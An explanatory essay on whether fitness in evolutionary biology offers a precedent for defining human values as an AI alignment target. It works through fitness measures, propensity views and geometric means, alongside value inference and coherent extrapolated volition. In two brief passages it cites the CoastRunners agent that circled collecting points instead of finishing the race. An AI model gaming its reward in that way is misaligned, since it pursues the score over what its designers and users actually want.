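# Can Inclusive Fitness Serve as a Model for Defining Human Values?

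## Fitness, human values and the argument that links them

In natural selection, inherited traits that help organisms survive and reproduce become more common from one generation to the next. Fitness measures how well a type of organism, or a single individual, tends to survive and reproduce. Biologists use this measure even though it varies with the environment, with what other organisms are doing and with which individual is being measured.

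Some writers on AI alignment, the effort to make artificial intelligence act on what people want or value, see fitness as a precedent for human values. Fitness varies with circumstances and between individuals but is still a working concept, so perhaps "human values" can be one too. Critics conclude from the same kinds of variation in people's values that the phrase is too loose to build anything on. How far the precedent applies depends on how fitness works, so the biology comes first.

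### Fitness in a field of plants

Suppose a field has 100 plants that live for one year and breed without mates. Twenty are type A and 80 are type B, and offspring inherit their parent's type. An A plant leaves three surviving offspring on average, and a B plant leaves two. The next year the field has 60 A plants and 160 B plants, so A's share has risen from 20% to about 27%. If the offspring counts stay the same, A's share reaches 36% after two years, 46% after three and 56% after four. A becomes the majority without any plant changing type, because A plants leave more descendants.

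Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026), in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, give the general rule. A type's expected share in the next generation is its present share, multiplied by its own fitness and divided by the average fitness of the population:

p′ = p × w / w̄

In the field, the average is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, and 0.2 × 3 / 2.2 is about 0.27.

Three and two are the absolute fitnesses of A and B, their expected numbers of surviving offspring. Relative fitness keeps only the ratio, so if B is set at 1, A is 1.5, and the resulting shares are the same. If poor soil cuts the offspring counts to 0.9 and 0.6, the ratio is still 1.5 and A gains on B exactly as before, but the field is dying out, with 66 plants after one year and 45 after two. Relative fitness alone cannot reveal this decline. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* assigns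 absolute fitness to questions about extinction and relative fitness to the chance that a new mutation takes over.

These numbers depend on the environment as well as on the A plants. If A does well because its deep roots reach water in dry ground, then in a wet field those roots waste resources. There A leaves two offspring and B three, and from the same start A's share falls to 14%. *Mapping the Environmental Fitness Landscape of a Synthetic Gene Circuit* gives a real example, yeast with an engineered gene for resistance to the drug Zeocin. When the drug is present, cells with high expression of the gene divide much faster than cells with low expression. Without the drug, resistance no longer gives them this advantage. Philosophers therefore include the environment in the definition of fitness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* uses the formula "x is fitter than y in E",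 where E is an environment, and the comparison is incomplete without E.

*Inclusive fitness and kin selection* addresses several puzzles, one of which is why some insects never breed. Biologists explain this with inclusive fitness, which online forums often call "inclusive genetic fitness". An individual's inclusive fitness is its reproduction without help from others, plus its effects on others' reproduction, with each effect weighted by relatedness. Relatedness is how much more likely another individual is than a random member of the population to carry the same gene variants. This is why Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Thou Art Godshatter*, can count a sister as one-half related to you and disregard the 95% of your genes that you share with chimpanzees.

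### Why alignment seems to need a definition

In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to get more of it. Somebody has to decide what earns the reward. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) describes an agent trained to maximise its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The agent went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. A badly chosen reward does little harm in a game. Gabriel warns that for broader objectives, developers will probably have to settle for a proxy, a stand-in for what they care about, and that even when the proxy is almost right, the outcome that scores highest on it could be a disaster.

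Giving a machine human values could mean several things. Gabriel distinguishes six possible objects of alignment: a person's instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences shown in the person's behaviour, the preferences the person would have if rational and informed, the person's objective interests, and what the AI morally ought to do according to an individual or a society. These can easily conflict. When a man asks for a fifth alcoholic drink, his instruction and behaviour both favour serving it, but his informed preferences and his interests probably favour water.

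Developers also cannot avoid the choice by letting a system learn values from examples. Gabriel notes that they would still have to decide whose behaviour to include in the data, and whether to exclude sociopaths.

### The objection from heterogeneity

The mild form of the objection is that people disagree about values. Slate Star Codex's *Fundamental Value Differences Are Not That Fundamental* quotes the blogger Ozy, who is "an incomprehensible moral mutant" from a conservative's point of view and who denies that conservatives are working for the same goals. The post argues that such differences are shallower than they look, which may be right for many political disputes.

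The objection still holds without irreconcilable camps, however, because the same problem arises within a single person. A woman of sixty does not want what she wanted at twenty, and she may put candour before kindness in a business meeting and kindness before candour at a funeral. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's point that people who have had few opportunities and little hope reconcile themselves to deprivation and come to want less. Their stated wishes therefore partly reflect what life has allowed them. People also treat some of their values as open to trade and others as fixed. Someone who would happily give up a window seat for a cheaper ticket may refuse to break a religious food taboo for any amount of money.

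The objection's main force comes from the difficulty of inferring a person's values. Many different reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal, a problem that Gabriel, following the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, calls degeneracy. Suppose a woman loses at chess to her nephew. She may want to win and be playing badly, or she may want him to win and be playing well. Her moves are the same either way, so an observer can choose between the two readings only by assuming something about how rational she is. The observer must also decide whether a craving caused by her medication counts as hers, which statement stands if she says one thing in March and the opposite in April, and how a preference she formed in ordinary life carries over to a situation nobody has ever been in. Different answers yield different values, and nothing in her brain marks one set as the true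 one. An AI looking for her values would therefore have no hidden list to find, and its conclusions would depend partly on the theory it started with.

One can resist that last step, because difficulty in inferring something is not evidence that it is absent, and much of what the objection lists is difficulty of this kind. To conclude that "human values" names nothing definite, the objection's defenders need the stronger premise that either no set of values fits a person well or many conflicting sets fit equally well. The chess game gives some support to the second alternative, at least if behaviour is the only evidence.

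### The argument by analogy

The reply from fitness runs as follows.

1. An organism's fitness varies with its environment, with what other organisms do, and with which organism it is.
2. Fitness is nevertheless a respectable scientific concept.
3. So a quantity can vary with context and with its bearer and still be coherent.
4. Variation of this kind therefore does not, on its own, make "human values" incoherent.

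The example of the field of plants is enough to support premise 1. Premise 2 also has good evidence. Virologists use fitness to forecast which strains will spread, which they could not do if the concept were empty. *Concepts and methods for predicting viral evolution* describes a method built around a fitness model, which predicts the relative growth of competing branches of the virus from genetic and molecular traits that can be measured independently.

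Fitness is a respectable concept, but biologists do not agree on one definition of it. *Measured, modeled, and causal conceptions of fitness* opens by noting how many seemingly incompatible concepts of fitness are in use, and quotes the biologist Stephen Stearns's quip that fitness is "Something everyone understands but no one can define precisely". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a long-standing complaint that if "fitter" just means "leaves more offspring", then the survival of the fittest is a tautology, and shows how hard philosophers have found it to write a definition that avoids both this charge and counterexamples. Premise 2 is therefore false if it means that biologists agree on one definition, but the argument needs only the claim that the concept works in practice, which is true.

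Step 3 is very easy to support, and weight would support it as well as fitness does. A person weighs about a sixth as much on the Moon, and different people weigh different amounts, yet nobody calls weight incoherent. Fitness is the more interesting comparison because it shares more of the difficulties that values have. It depends on what others do, it has rival measures, and biologists argue about what sort of thing has fitness. If biologists have found ways to handle those difficulties, people trying to define human values might be able to borrow them.

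If the argument succeeds, it shows only that heterogeneity is not a decisive objection, so anyone who thinks "human values" is incoherent needs another reason. It does not show that a usable target exists, a target being whatever developers build or train an AI to bring about. Values might still fail because there may be nothing to count that is comparable to the seedlings a botanist counts to measure fitness. A definition might also work well for describing people but badly for steering a machine. Fitness has mostly been used for description, and Smith and colleagues expressly decline to claim that evolution maximises it on any of its measures.

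### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Fitness enters discussions of human values in several ways, and it is easy to slide between these claims:

- One can define human values in the way that biologists define fitness.
- Selection for fitness produced human values.
- People should equate human values with fitness.

The argument by analogy concerns only the form of a definition. The definition would be a rule that takes a person and a situation and gives an answer, as a fitness measure does with an organism and an environment. Such a rule could exist even if people got all their values from their parents and schools and none from their genes.

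Few people in this debate dispute the historical claim that selection, with allowances for culture, produced human values. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky takes this claim for granted and asks why a process that works through reproductive success left people with any motive except inclusive fitness. His question makes sense only if human values differ from the criterion that shaped them.

Equating values with fitness is another matter. Nate Soares, an alignment researcher who posts as So8res, tests the idea in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* with an offer: someone kills you now and replaces you with an entity that uses your atoms to promote the inclusive fitness of your particular genes, as hard as atoms can. A person whose values really were fitness ought to jump at it. Soares would not, and few readers will. (He uses the case in a larger argument, that evolution failed to make humans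 pursue fitness.)

Published work does not always separate the claims. *Evolutionary Naturalism and the Logical Structure of Valuation* comes closest to the argument by analogy, since it uses fitness as the model for valuation and concludes that values are relational and subjective "yet still objective in important ways". But it also calls fitness the fundamental valuational concept for humans and all other creatures. The argument by analogy does not depend on this further claim, which goes well beyond the form of definitions.

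### Four tests

The definition of fitness can vary acceptably because it varies in an orderly way. If a definition of human values is also allowed to vary, it has to be orderly in the same respects, and it also has to meet a demand that biologists rarely place on fitness.

1. One rule for every bearer. Types A and B have different fitnesses, but the botanist gets both by counting surviving offspring. "What this person would choose if well informed" is likewise a single rule, however much the answers differ. A definition that went by considered judgement for philosophers and by shopping habits for everyone else would not be, and whoever wrote it would have quietly decided whose reflection counts.

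2. A definite answer once the context is given. In the dry field A is fitter than B, and there is no more to ask. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* makes the point generally: fix the environment, and what evolution selects for is simply the traits that are useful in it. The same commenter thinks it "a bit of a category mistake" to ask for the inclusive fitness of a whole species, so the concept has limits even at home. The test matters because an AI acts in particular situations. If it has every fact about the person and the situation and the definition still allows two answers, the context is not to blame for the variation.

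3. Something outside the definition settles the choices in it. Should the botanist use absolute or relative fitness? That depends on whether she wants to know if the field will survive or which type will take it over. Autzen and Okasha, in *On geometric mean fitness* (2022), hold that no fitness measure is universally correct, and that the right one depends on the question and on the assumptions of the model. It is harder to see what could play this part for values. Someone who prefers a man's informed wishes to his present ones because they matter more has used a value to define values. And Gabriel argues that no study of what people do or believe can show by itself what an AI ought to do.

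4. Still sound when optimised. If the botanist's measure is slightly off, her forecast is slightly off. A target is less forgiving, because a powerful system searches for whatever scores highest, and the highest scores may lie exactly where the definition and the things people care about part company. Passing the other tests is no protection. The CoastRunners score applied one rule to every player and gave a definite number at every moment, and the boat still went round in circles.

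## Identical twins with different numbers of offspring: fitness and values as dispositions

The botanist calculated the fitness of each type of plant by counting surviving offspring. This works well enough with a hundred plants, but it can give a silly answer with two organisms. The philosopher Michael Scriven showed this in 1959 with a story that Sober (2019) retells in *Fitness and the Twins*. Two identical twins have the same genes and bodies and live in the same place. Lightning kills one before it breeds (in Scriven's version, a bomb or a falling tree does), and the other has offspring.

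If fitness is the number of offspring an organism actually has, the survivor was the fitter twin, although the two differed only in luck. The definition is also open to the tautology complaint, because fitness defined this way cannot explain why the survivor left more offspring.

In the late 1970s Robert Brandon, and separately Susan Mills and John Beatty, answered it by treating fitness as a propensity, a disposition to produce outcomes with certain probabilities. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and its fragility helps to explain why it breaks when somebody does. In the same way, the twins had equal chances of leaving no offspring, one, two or more, so they were equally fit, and one was unlucky. Brandon's formula, as Pence and Ramsey (2013), in *A New Foundation for the Propensity Interpretation of Fitness*, give it, is in simplified notation

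A(O, E) = Σ P(Qᵢ) × Qᵢ

Here O is the organism, E is its environment, each Qᵢ is a possible number of offspring, and P(Qᵢ) is the probability that O has that number in E. In *The Two Faces of Fitness*, Sober (2001) gives the example of an organism with a 50% chance of having no offspring, a 25% chance of one, and a 12.5% chance each of two and of three. Its expected number is 0 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.375 = 0.875. No organism can have exactly that many offspring, but it is roughly the average this one would have if it could live its life again and again in identical circumstances.

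In a later paper, Sober accepts that fitness differs from actual reproduction but doubts that the twin example proves it. If one twin stood on a mountain top and the other at its foot when the lightning struck, they were in different environments and perhaps differed in fitness. Even if they stood shoulder to shoulder, their positions differed slightly, which may have given them different chances of being hit. Evolutionary theory doesn't settle whether the two places count as "the same" environment.

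### How many generations to count

Brandon's formula covers only one generation. In 1989 Beatty and Finsen (Susan Mills under a later name) criticized their own proposal and questioned this limit. Fruit flies with a "grandchildless" mutation have the normal number of offspring, but all the offspring are sterile, so counting offspring misses the damage. Counting grandchildren would solve the problem in this case, but Pence and Ramsey point to mutations in other species that lead to sterility dozens of generations later.

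Sober gives a less extreme example than sterility, taken from R. A. Fisher's theory of the sex ratio. One female has five sons and five daughters, and another has ten daughters. They have the same number of offspring, but if males are scarce, the first will probably have more grandchildren. In human records, it seems to matter less whether one counts children or grandchildren. Bolund (2017) used Finnish genealogies to estimate the genetic correlation between the two counts at between 0.79 and 0.92. The number of grandchildren was only a slightly better guide to long-term genetic success than the number of children.

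Sober thinks biologists often need not choose. One baby may have the better chance of reaching 20 and another the better chance of reaching 60, and there is no paradox in that. Pence and Ramsey want a single definition for every case, and theirs has no last generation:

F = exp( lim(t→∞) (1/t) ∫ Pr(ω) × ln φ(ω, t) dω )

It is easiest to read from the inside out.

- ω is one possible history of the organism's descendants, and Pr(ω) is the probability of that history.
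- φ(ω, t) is the number of descendants at time t in that history.
- ln is the natural logarithm. Populations grow by multiplying, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. (They also penalise erratic growth.)
- The integral averages over all the possible histories.
- Dividing by t turns total growth into growth per unit of time, and the limit pushes t further and further into the future.
- exp undoes the logarithm, so F is the factor by which the line of descent typically multiplies in each unit of time.

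Suppose one organism has two offspring at age five and then dies, another does the same at age ten, and their descendants repeat these patterns. Brandon's formula gives both organisms a fitness of 2. But the first line doubles every five years and the second every ten, so the long-run formula gives about 1.15 and 1.07 per year. Unlike Brandon's formula, it accounts for the advantage of breeding early.

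Brandon objected to earlier long-term measures of fitness, arguing that selection acts one generation at a time and cannot respond to the distant future. Pence and Ramsey reply that uranium also decays in the present, yet physicists describe it by a half-life that may run to thousands of years. This answers the charge that long-term measures are incoherent, but a more practical worry remains. *The evolution of intergenerational discounting in offspring quality* (2005) notes that mutation, sex and recombination keep changing traits, so the link between an organism's traits and its remote descendants is lost.

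The formula also needs strong assumptions. It excludes crowding and chaotic population changes, which Pence and Ramsey leave to more elaborate models. Extinction is also a problem, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Read literally, the formula gives a fitness of zero to any organism that might die childless, including both twins. The definition therefore depends heavily on some way around this problem. Pence and Ramsey assume that the line always keeps some chance of survival, concede that this is biologically unrealistic, and suggest counting a line as extinct when it falls below some small size.

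Other philosophers let the time horizon for fitness depend on the biologist's purpose. Millstein, in *Probability in Biology*, defines fitness as a propensity to survive and reproduce over a specified number of generations. Abrams (2009) holds that "fitter" is always relative to an evolutionary effect one wants to explain. On both views, a biologist still has to choose the horizon, but she can base that choice on what she wants to explain.

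### Whether fitness causes anything

Fragility helps cause a glass to break, but whether fitness causes anything in the same way is disputed. In *Two Ways of Thinking about Fitness and Natural Selection*, Matthen and Ariew (2002) distinguish "vernacular" fitness, an organism's overall competitive advantage, from "predictive" fitness, the expected rate of increase used in the equations of population genetics. They compare predictive fitness to the expected return on an investment, which is an estimate of the investment's future growth rather than a cause of it.

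Matthen and Ariew also argue against sorting individual deaths into those caused by selection and those caused by chance. If a weak-sighted animal walks off a cliff, its death looks like selection, and if lightning kills a sharp-sighted one, its death looks like chance. They reply that a fair coin can land heads twice in four tosses or four times in four, and the same set-up explains both results. Chance is not an extra force that produces the rarer one.

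On the causal side, Frédéric Bouchard and Alexander Rosenberg (2004) define fitness as the ability to solve the design problems that an environment sets. A dark moth on a soot-blackened branch is harder for birds to see, however many offspring it ends up having. Pence and Ramsey add that the statistical view owed much of its appeal to counterexamples to defining fitness as expected number of offspring, which they think their formula removes. Mayne, in *The Conceptual Foundation of the Propensity Interpretation of Fitness*, treats the claim that fitness is a causal disposition as the core of the interpretation and asks what else, at minimum, its defenders must accept.

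In *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection*, Jeler takes up an old example of Sober's, in which type A is more vulnerable to disease, type B is more vulnerable to predators, and the two dangers cancel exactly. The types are equally fit, so defining selection by differences in fitness implies that none is occurring, even though disease and predators are removing animals because of their traits. Jeler concludes that selection is better defined by particular traits that cause differences in reproduction. Fitness is then the net total of the traits' effects. This seems the best reading of the example, and it leaves fitness just as useful for forecasting.

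A person's values raise the same question. "She values her health" might describe one of the causes of her choices, or it might only summarise them. A summary is enough for a shopkeeper deciding how many cigarettes to stock, but not for an AI that is supposed to help her, because her purchases include some she regrets.

### A smoker who wants to quit

Suppose Anna smokes twenty cigarettes a day and says she wants to stop, but then buys another packet. If her values are whatever she chooses, she values smoking, and what she says about quitting is no evidence of her values. "People choose what they value" then becomes true by definition, just as "the fittest survive" does if "the fittest" means those that survive. It also becomes impossible for Anna to make a choice that is bad by her own values.

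Like the unlucky twin's fitness, a value can be understood as a disposition, in this case to choose or endorse something under stated conditions, whether or not those conditions ever occur. In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989, reprinted 2009), the philosopher David Lewis proposes a general form of this idea, in which something of the right category is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He then asks what valuing is, which things can be values, what makes conditions ideal, and who "we" are. To value a thing, he answers, is to desire to desire it. Anna desires cigarettes but wishes she did not, so in Lewis's sense she does not value smoking. His ideal conditions are the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing in question.

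Other conditions are possible, and Anna's answer may change with them:

| Conditions | What Anna would choose |
| --- | --- |
| Friday evening in a bar, six hours after her last cigarette | To buy the packet |
| Sunday morning, just after a cigarette | To have her sister hide the packet |
| Full knowledge of her own medical risks | To quit |
| The same knowledge, and a vivid memory of smoking with her late father | To quit, except on his birthday |

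All four are real dispositions of the same woman, just as a plant can be disposed to leave three offspring in a dry field and two in a wet one. A botanist can report the plant's fitness in each field without deciding which is its true fitness, and the field where the plant grows determines which figure applies. An AI deciding whether to order Anna's cigarettes needs to know which row to act on. Knowing that she is in the bar doesn't help, because the bar is where she makes the choice she regrets.

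The best-known proposal of this kind in AI alignment is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) put forward as the objective for a friendly AI. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* explains it with two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is A and his volition is B, so someone who knows where the diamond is would not help him by handing over A. CEV extends this to humanity. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an AI would predict what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together, and would work from the desires that converge.

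Fred's case is easy because he has one settled aim and lacks one fact. Anna may already know every fact about smoking. Her Friday self and her Sunday self differ because of a craving, and to discount it an AI needs the clause about the people we wish we were, which gives her wishes about herself authority over her other wishes. Giving them that authority may well be right, but the designer has to make that choice, because facts about her brain and behaviour don't determine it.

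The definition passes the first of the four tests because the same rule can give different answers for different people. If Anna's brother knows the risks as well as she does and would go on smoking, then they have different values, just as the two types of plant in the botanist's field have different fitnesses. This difference becomes a problem only when the definition is about what "we" value. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, says dispositional theories face a recurring problem because people may not all be disposed to respond alike. CEV deals with this by acting where people's wishes converge, so how much it could do depends on how far they converge.

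The second test, which requires a definite answer once the context is given, is harder to pass. There is evidence that even the order of questions in a survey changes how people assess their own values. In a study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, people disagreed about which answer to a puzzle about gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. So even a fully informed Anna may reach different conclusions depending on whether she hears first about lung cancer or about the pleasures she would lose. A designer could fix the order or average over many orders, but either would be another choice about the conditions.

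### Wants and mistakes in the same behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), the source of the survey and gambling evidence above, shows that a machine could not work out from Anna's behaviour alone which of her cigarettes were mistakes, however long it watched her. Observing her behaviour alone would therefore not remove the need for someone to choose.

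They describe a person by two unknowns. A reward function R states how much the person wants each outcome, and a planner p turns wants into behaviour, with all the person's biases built in. The observer sees only the result, the policy π, which is what the person does in every situation. Any pair for which p(R) = π fits the evidence perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann even grant the observer complete knowledge of π, so that further watching can add nothing. Several readings of Anna still fit:

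- She wants to quit, and her cravings often defeat her.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and she succeeds every time.
- She wants nothing at all, and simply behaves this way.
- She wants to avoid everything she does, and she is perfectly bad at getting what she wants.

Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate Anna's behaviour. The last three readings need almost nothing more, because a short instruction turns her behaviour into the matching wants and planner. The sensible reading also needs a detailed account of her biases. To use their example, it would have to explain why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. So a preference for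 simplicity favours the absurd readings.

It also fails to distinguish the sensible reading from its opposite. If we reverse all of Anna's wants and replace her planner with one that treats every want as its negative, the two reversals cancel and her behaviour stays the same. The program grows by little more than two minus signs, but an AI that picked this reading would work to keep her smoking.

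It is easy to prove that every reward function fits some planner, and the reversal holds for any reasonable programming language. But program length depends on the language, and one could contrive a language in which the sensible reading is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible reading is much longer than the rest, and support this with evidence about how intricate and variable human judgements of rationality are. People judge one another's mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a small set of them plus a lot of data would be enough to learn what people want.

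Later work has mostly looked for assumptions that are easy to accept. One approach is to begin with cases where the wants are already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes researchers who judged people's skill at a driving task by assuming that they did not want to hit obstacles. A machine can learn from such cases how wants turn into behaviour, then apply the lesson where the wants are unknown. This is sensible, but deciding which cases count as known still involves the normative assumption. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the assumption that a person's way of acting stays fixed, and models someone who is still learning what to do. That suits a person whose mistakes fade with experience, but Anna has smoked for twenty years and her mistakes may not fade.

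Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study errors that persist. In their model, a user repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates, forms beliefs from the results, and favours the options that seem best. A biased user misperceives some results. For example, if a user recognises every success but mistakes 40% of failures for successes, an option that succeeds half the time will seem to succeed 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 70% of the time. A user who perceives results accurately, and whose option really does succeed 70% of the time, would behave in exactly the same way, so an observer could not tell the two users apart however long they watched.

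Some biases are easier to detect if the observer can interfere with outcomes. With confirmation bias, the surer people are that an option is good, the more of its failures they overlook. Biechy and colleagues have the observer make a favoured option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives it up, while a user with confirmation bias carries on if confident enough at the start. With enough forced failures, the observer can tell the two apart almost without error. The test can fail against a fixed bias. For example, a user who misses some successes but recognises every failure sees a run of failures just as an unbiased user would.

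This is real progress on detecting bias, but the general result still holds. Both users in the model want successes, and the modellers decided what counts as one. In Anna's case, the dispute is whether the relief she gets from a cigarette is a success or part of the trap.

### What counting offspring can check

Biologists also make choices in defining fitness, but they can measure it by counting. *Fitness in Evolutionary Biology* (Hansen, 2018) gives the standard method of dividing the number of a type after an episode of selection by the number before it. If birds eat 1% of dark moths and 2% of light ones, the survival fitness is 0.99 for dark moths and 0.98 for light ones, so a biologist who predicted that light moths would survive better was wrong.

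A single organism's number of offspring is weak evidence of its fitness. Sober compares estimating one animal's fitness from its one life to estimating a coin's bias from one toss. But if a thousand coins are tossed once each, the share of heads is a good estimate of their average bias, even if their biases differ. Biologists therefore measure the fitness of traits, which many organisms share, and usually don't need to know the fitness of either twin.

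Anna is in some ways easier to study than a twin. She lives only once, but she passes the tobacco counter thousands of times, so an observer can measure her Friday disposition quite well. Claims about what people would choose under better conditions are also partly testable. If someone predicts that smokers who understand their own risks would choose to quit, a clinic can inform a thousand smokers of their risks and count how many choose to quit. But no clinic can make them think much faster or have grown up further together, so much of CEV can't be tested this way.

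The choice of conditions is even harder to check. In biology, a bad definition tends to produce bad forecasts. Flies with the grandchildless mutation have as many offspring as other flies but no descendants two generations later, so a biologist who wants to predict which types last has a reason to look further ahead. Suppose one designer defines Anna's values by what she would choose if informed, and another by what she would choose if free of craving. Both could predict her choices under their own conditions perfectly, and no later event would show that either had picked the wrong conditions. If she quits and is glad of it a year later, that is some evidence that she was helped. But people also come to be glad of what they have grown used to, and letting her later gladness decide means choosing a third set of conditions.

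## Good years and bad years: averaging fitness and values over contexts

A plant's fitness depends on whether its field is dry or wet, and many fields are dry in some years and wet in others. Suppose a field has two new types of annual plant, and good and bad years are equally common. Type A leaves two offspring every year. Type B leaves an average of 3.5 in a good year and one in a bad year.

| | Type A | Type B |
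| --- | --- | --- |
| Offspring in a good year | 2 | 3.5 |
| Offspring in a bad year | 2 | 1 |
| Arithmetic mean | 2 | 2.25 |
| Geometric mean | 2 | 1.87 |
| Growth over five good and five bad years | 1,024-fold | about 525-fold |

B is fitter by the arithmetic mean, the ordinary average. But after five good years and five bad ones, in any order, each original A plant has about twice as many descendants as each original B plant.

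This happens because one year's offspring are the next year's parents, so the yearly numbers multiply. A good year followed by a bad one turns one B plant into 3.5 and leaves it there, while one A plant becomes two and then four. A type that multiplied by √(3.5 × 1), or about 1.87, every year would grow exactly as fast as B does. That figure is B's geometric mean. The general formula, which *On geometric mean fitness* gives in slightly different notation, is

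G(X) = X₁^p₁ × X₂^p₂ × …

where X₁ is the number of offspring that type X leaves in the first kind of year, p₁ is the probability of that kind of year, and so on. In a large population with separate generations and no crowding, the type with the highest G eventually takes over. The probabilities matter a great deal. If three years in four were good, B's geometric mean would be about 2.56 and B would win. The two types break even when about 55% of years are good.

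If the weather is random, B's arithmetic mean still describes its growth averaged over every possible run of years. Over ten years, B multiplies about 3,325-fold on average, more than three times as much as A. But over four-fifths of that average comes from runs with at least seven good years, which happen only 17% of the time. B needs at least six good years in ten to finish ahead of A, which has a 38% chance of happening. The geometric mean predicts which will be ahead more reliably over longer periods, as B's chance of leading falls to about 14% after a hundred years and less than 1 in 2,000 after a thousand.

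### Shared luck and separate luck

So far, all the B plants have had their good and bad years together. Suppose instead that each B plant's number of offspring depends on where its seed lands. Every year, half the seeds land well and grow into plants that leave 3.5 offspring each, while the other half grow into plants that leave one. B now multiplies by about 2.25 every year, or 3,325-fold in a decade, and easily outgrows A.

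A single B plant has the same chances in both cases, so Brandon's formula, which averages over one organism's possible numbers of offspring, gives 2.25 both times. But B loses when its plants all do well or badly together and wins when each plant's luck is independent. To choose the right average, the botanist has to know how the plants' outcomes are correlated as well as each plant's chances.

Biologists call shared luck "between-generation variance" and separate luck "within-generation variance." In the 1970s the biologist John Gillespie proposed that within-generation variance also slightly lowers fitness, and that fitness in this case is the arithmetic mean minus the variance divided by n, the population size. This puzzled philosophers, because it makes a plant's fitness depend on how many other plants there are, even when those plants do nothing to it. Some took it as evidence that fitness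 is only a statistical summary and causes nothing.

*Much Ado About ‘N’othing*, a paper forthcoming in *The Journal of Philosophy*, argues that random variation in a type's numbers lowers its expected share of the population but does not affect its growth. Suppose a field has two A plants and two B plants. One extra B raises B's share from 50% to 60%, but one fewer lowers it to 33%. If a gain and a loss are equally likely, the expected number of B plants stays the same while B's expected share falls. With fifty plants of each type, the effect almost disappears. The paper compares this to breaking a glass of a very rare colour, which greatly changes that colour's share of the world's broken glass even though the glass is no more fragile for being rare.

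That seems right, and it removes one argument against treating fitness as a cause. The paper also claims that variance never lowers fitness, even when luck is shared, but this depends more on what one holds constant. Philosophers usually compare a type that always leaves two offspring with one that leaves one or three. The paper calls this unfair because, where growth multiplies, the two types should have equal geometric means. They do if the variable type leaves one or four, and then both types grow equally fast. But a botanist would make the same forecast for the field whether or not we say that variance lowers fitness.

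### The dispute over the right average

In the late 1980s and the 1990s, philosophers learned from examples like these that a type with more expected offspring can still be outgrown by its rival, and several adopted the geometric mean instead. Takacs and Bourrat (2022), in *The arithmetic mean of what?*, object to treating the geometric mean as the default, though they accept that it works in the standard examples. In one example they give, type A individuals leave five and six offspring in alternate generations, while type B individuals leave two and ten. B has the higher arithmetic mean, 6 against 5.5, but after ten generations a single A has 24.3 million descendants and a single B has 3.2 million.

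They first point out that an arithmetic mean gives the same answer if one averages the logarithms of the yearly multipliers. For the B plants in the botanist's field, ln 3.5 is about 1.25 and ln 1 is 0. The average is about 0.63, and undoing the logarithm gives 1.87 again. So it makes little sense to ask which mean is better without saying what one is averaging.

Takacs and Bourrat also prefer a growth rate that does not depend on the length of the time step, the instantaneous rate r. Suppose one human population grows by 20% every 20 years and another by 25% every 30 years. The second has the higher percentage, but over 30 years the first grows by a factor of 1.2^1.5, or about 1.31, so it is growing faster. People have children all year round, and nothing in their biology favours a 20-year step over a 30-year one.

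In their reply, *On geometric mean fitness*, Autzen and Okasha point out that if r means the logarithm of the average multiplier, it predicts the wrong winner when the environment fluctuates. In the botanist's field, r would be about 0.81 for B and 0.69 for A, but A takes over. The average of the logarithms, which they call the long-run growth rate, s, predicts the winner correctly. It is about 0.63 for B and 0.69 for A. Because s also works for organisms that breed continuously, the idea behind the geometric mean applies beyond organisms like annual plants.

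Takacs and Bourrat (2024), in *Context Matters*, reply that they had meant the average of the logarithms. Their good and bad years strictly alternated, and they admit that their original phrase "with equal probability" wrongly suggested chance. They agree that s is the obvious candidate when the weather is random. The dispute was largely about which quantity should be called r, though it had looked like one about mathematics.

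A disagreement does remain. Takacs and Bourrat think the long-run growth rate is the "best of the bunch" across the cases that biologists now study, while Autzen and Okasha think the search for a single best measure is a mistake. They give several cases in which popular measures fail:

- When coral reef fish compete for a small number of sites, the chance that a rare gene variant eventually spreads to the whole population can predict success better than the geometric mean does. The geometric mean becomes accurate as the population grows.
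- When selection is weak, the type that will eventually win may first spend a long time close to disappearing. The long-run growth rate is then a poor guide to the next few generations.
- When crowding limits a population, the right measure is sometimes r and sometimes the number of offspring a female can expect over her lifetime. Which one it is depends on whether crowding kills adults, kills the young or reduces fertility.

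These cases make a good argument against a universal measure. Doulcier (2020) goes further and denies that fitness is a general predictor of long-term success, because organisms and their environments depend on each other.

Autzen and Okasha report a consensus that a measure of fitness is correct for a given model if the type that scores highest on it, once established, cannot be displaced by a rare mutant. Biologists therefore can't choose whatever measure they like. If two of them disagree about whether to use r or lifetime offspring, they can work through the model to see which type resists invasion and check which measure ranks that type highest.

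Sarkar (2024), in *What Is, and What Good Is, Fitness?*, finds more agreement than disagreement in the exchange and supports using several measures of fitness. Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of modern evolutionary theory, already used several, and Sarkar is puzzled that philosophers expected only one. He also corrects both sides for treating separate generations as rare, since all annual plants and many insects, such as solitary bees, have them. He doubts whether the invasion criterion covers the largest evolutionary changes, in which a new body plan appears without replacing an old one.

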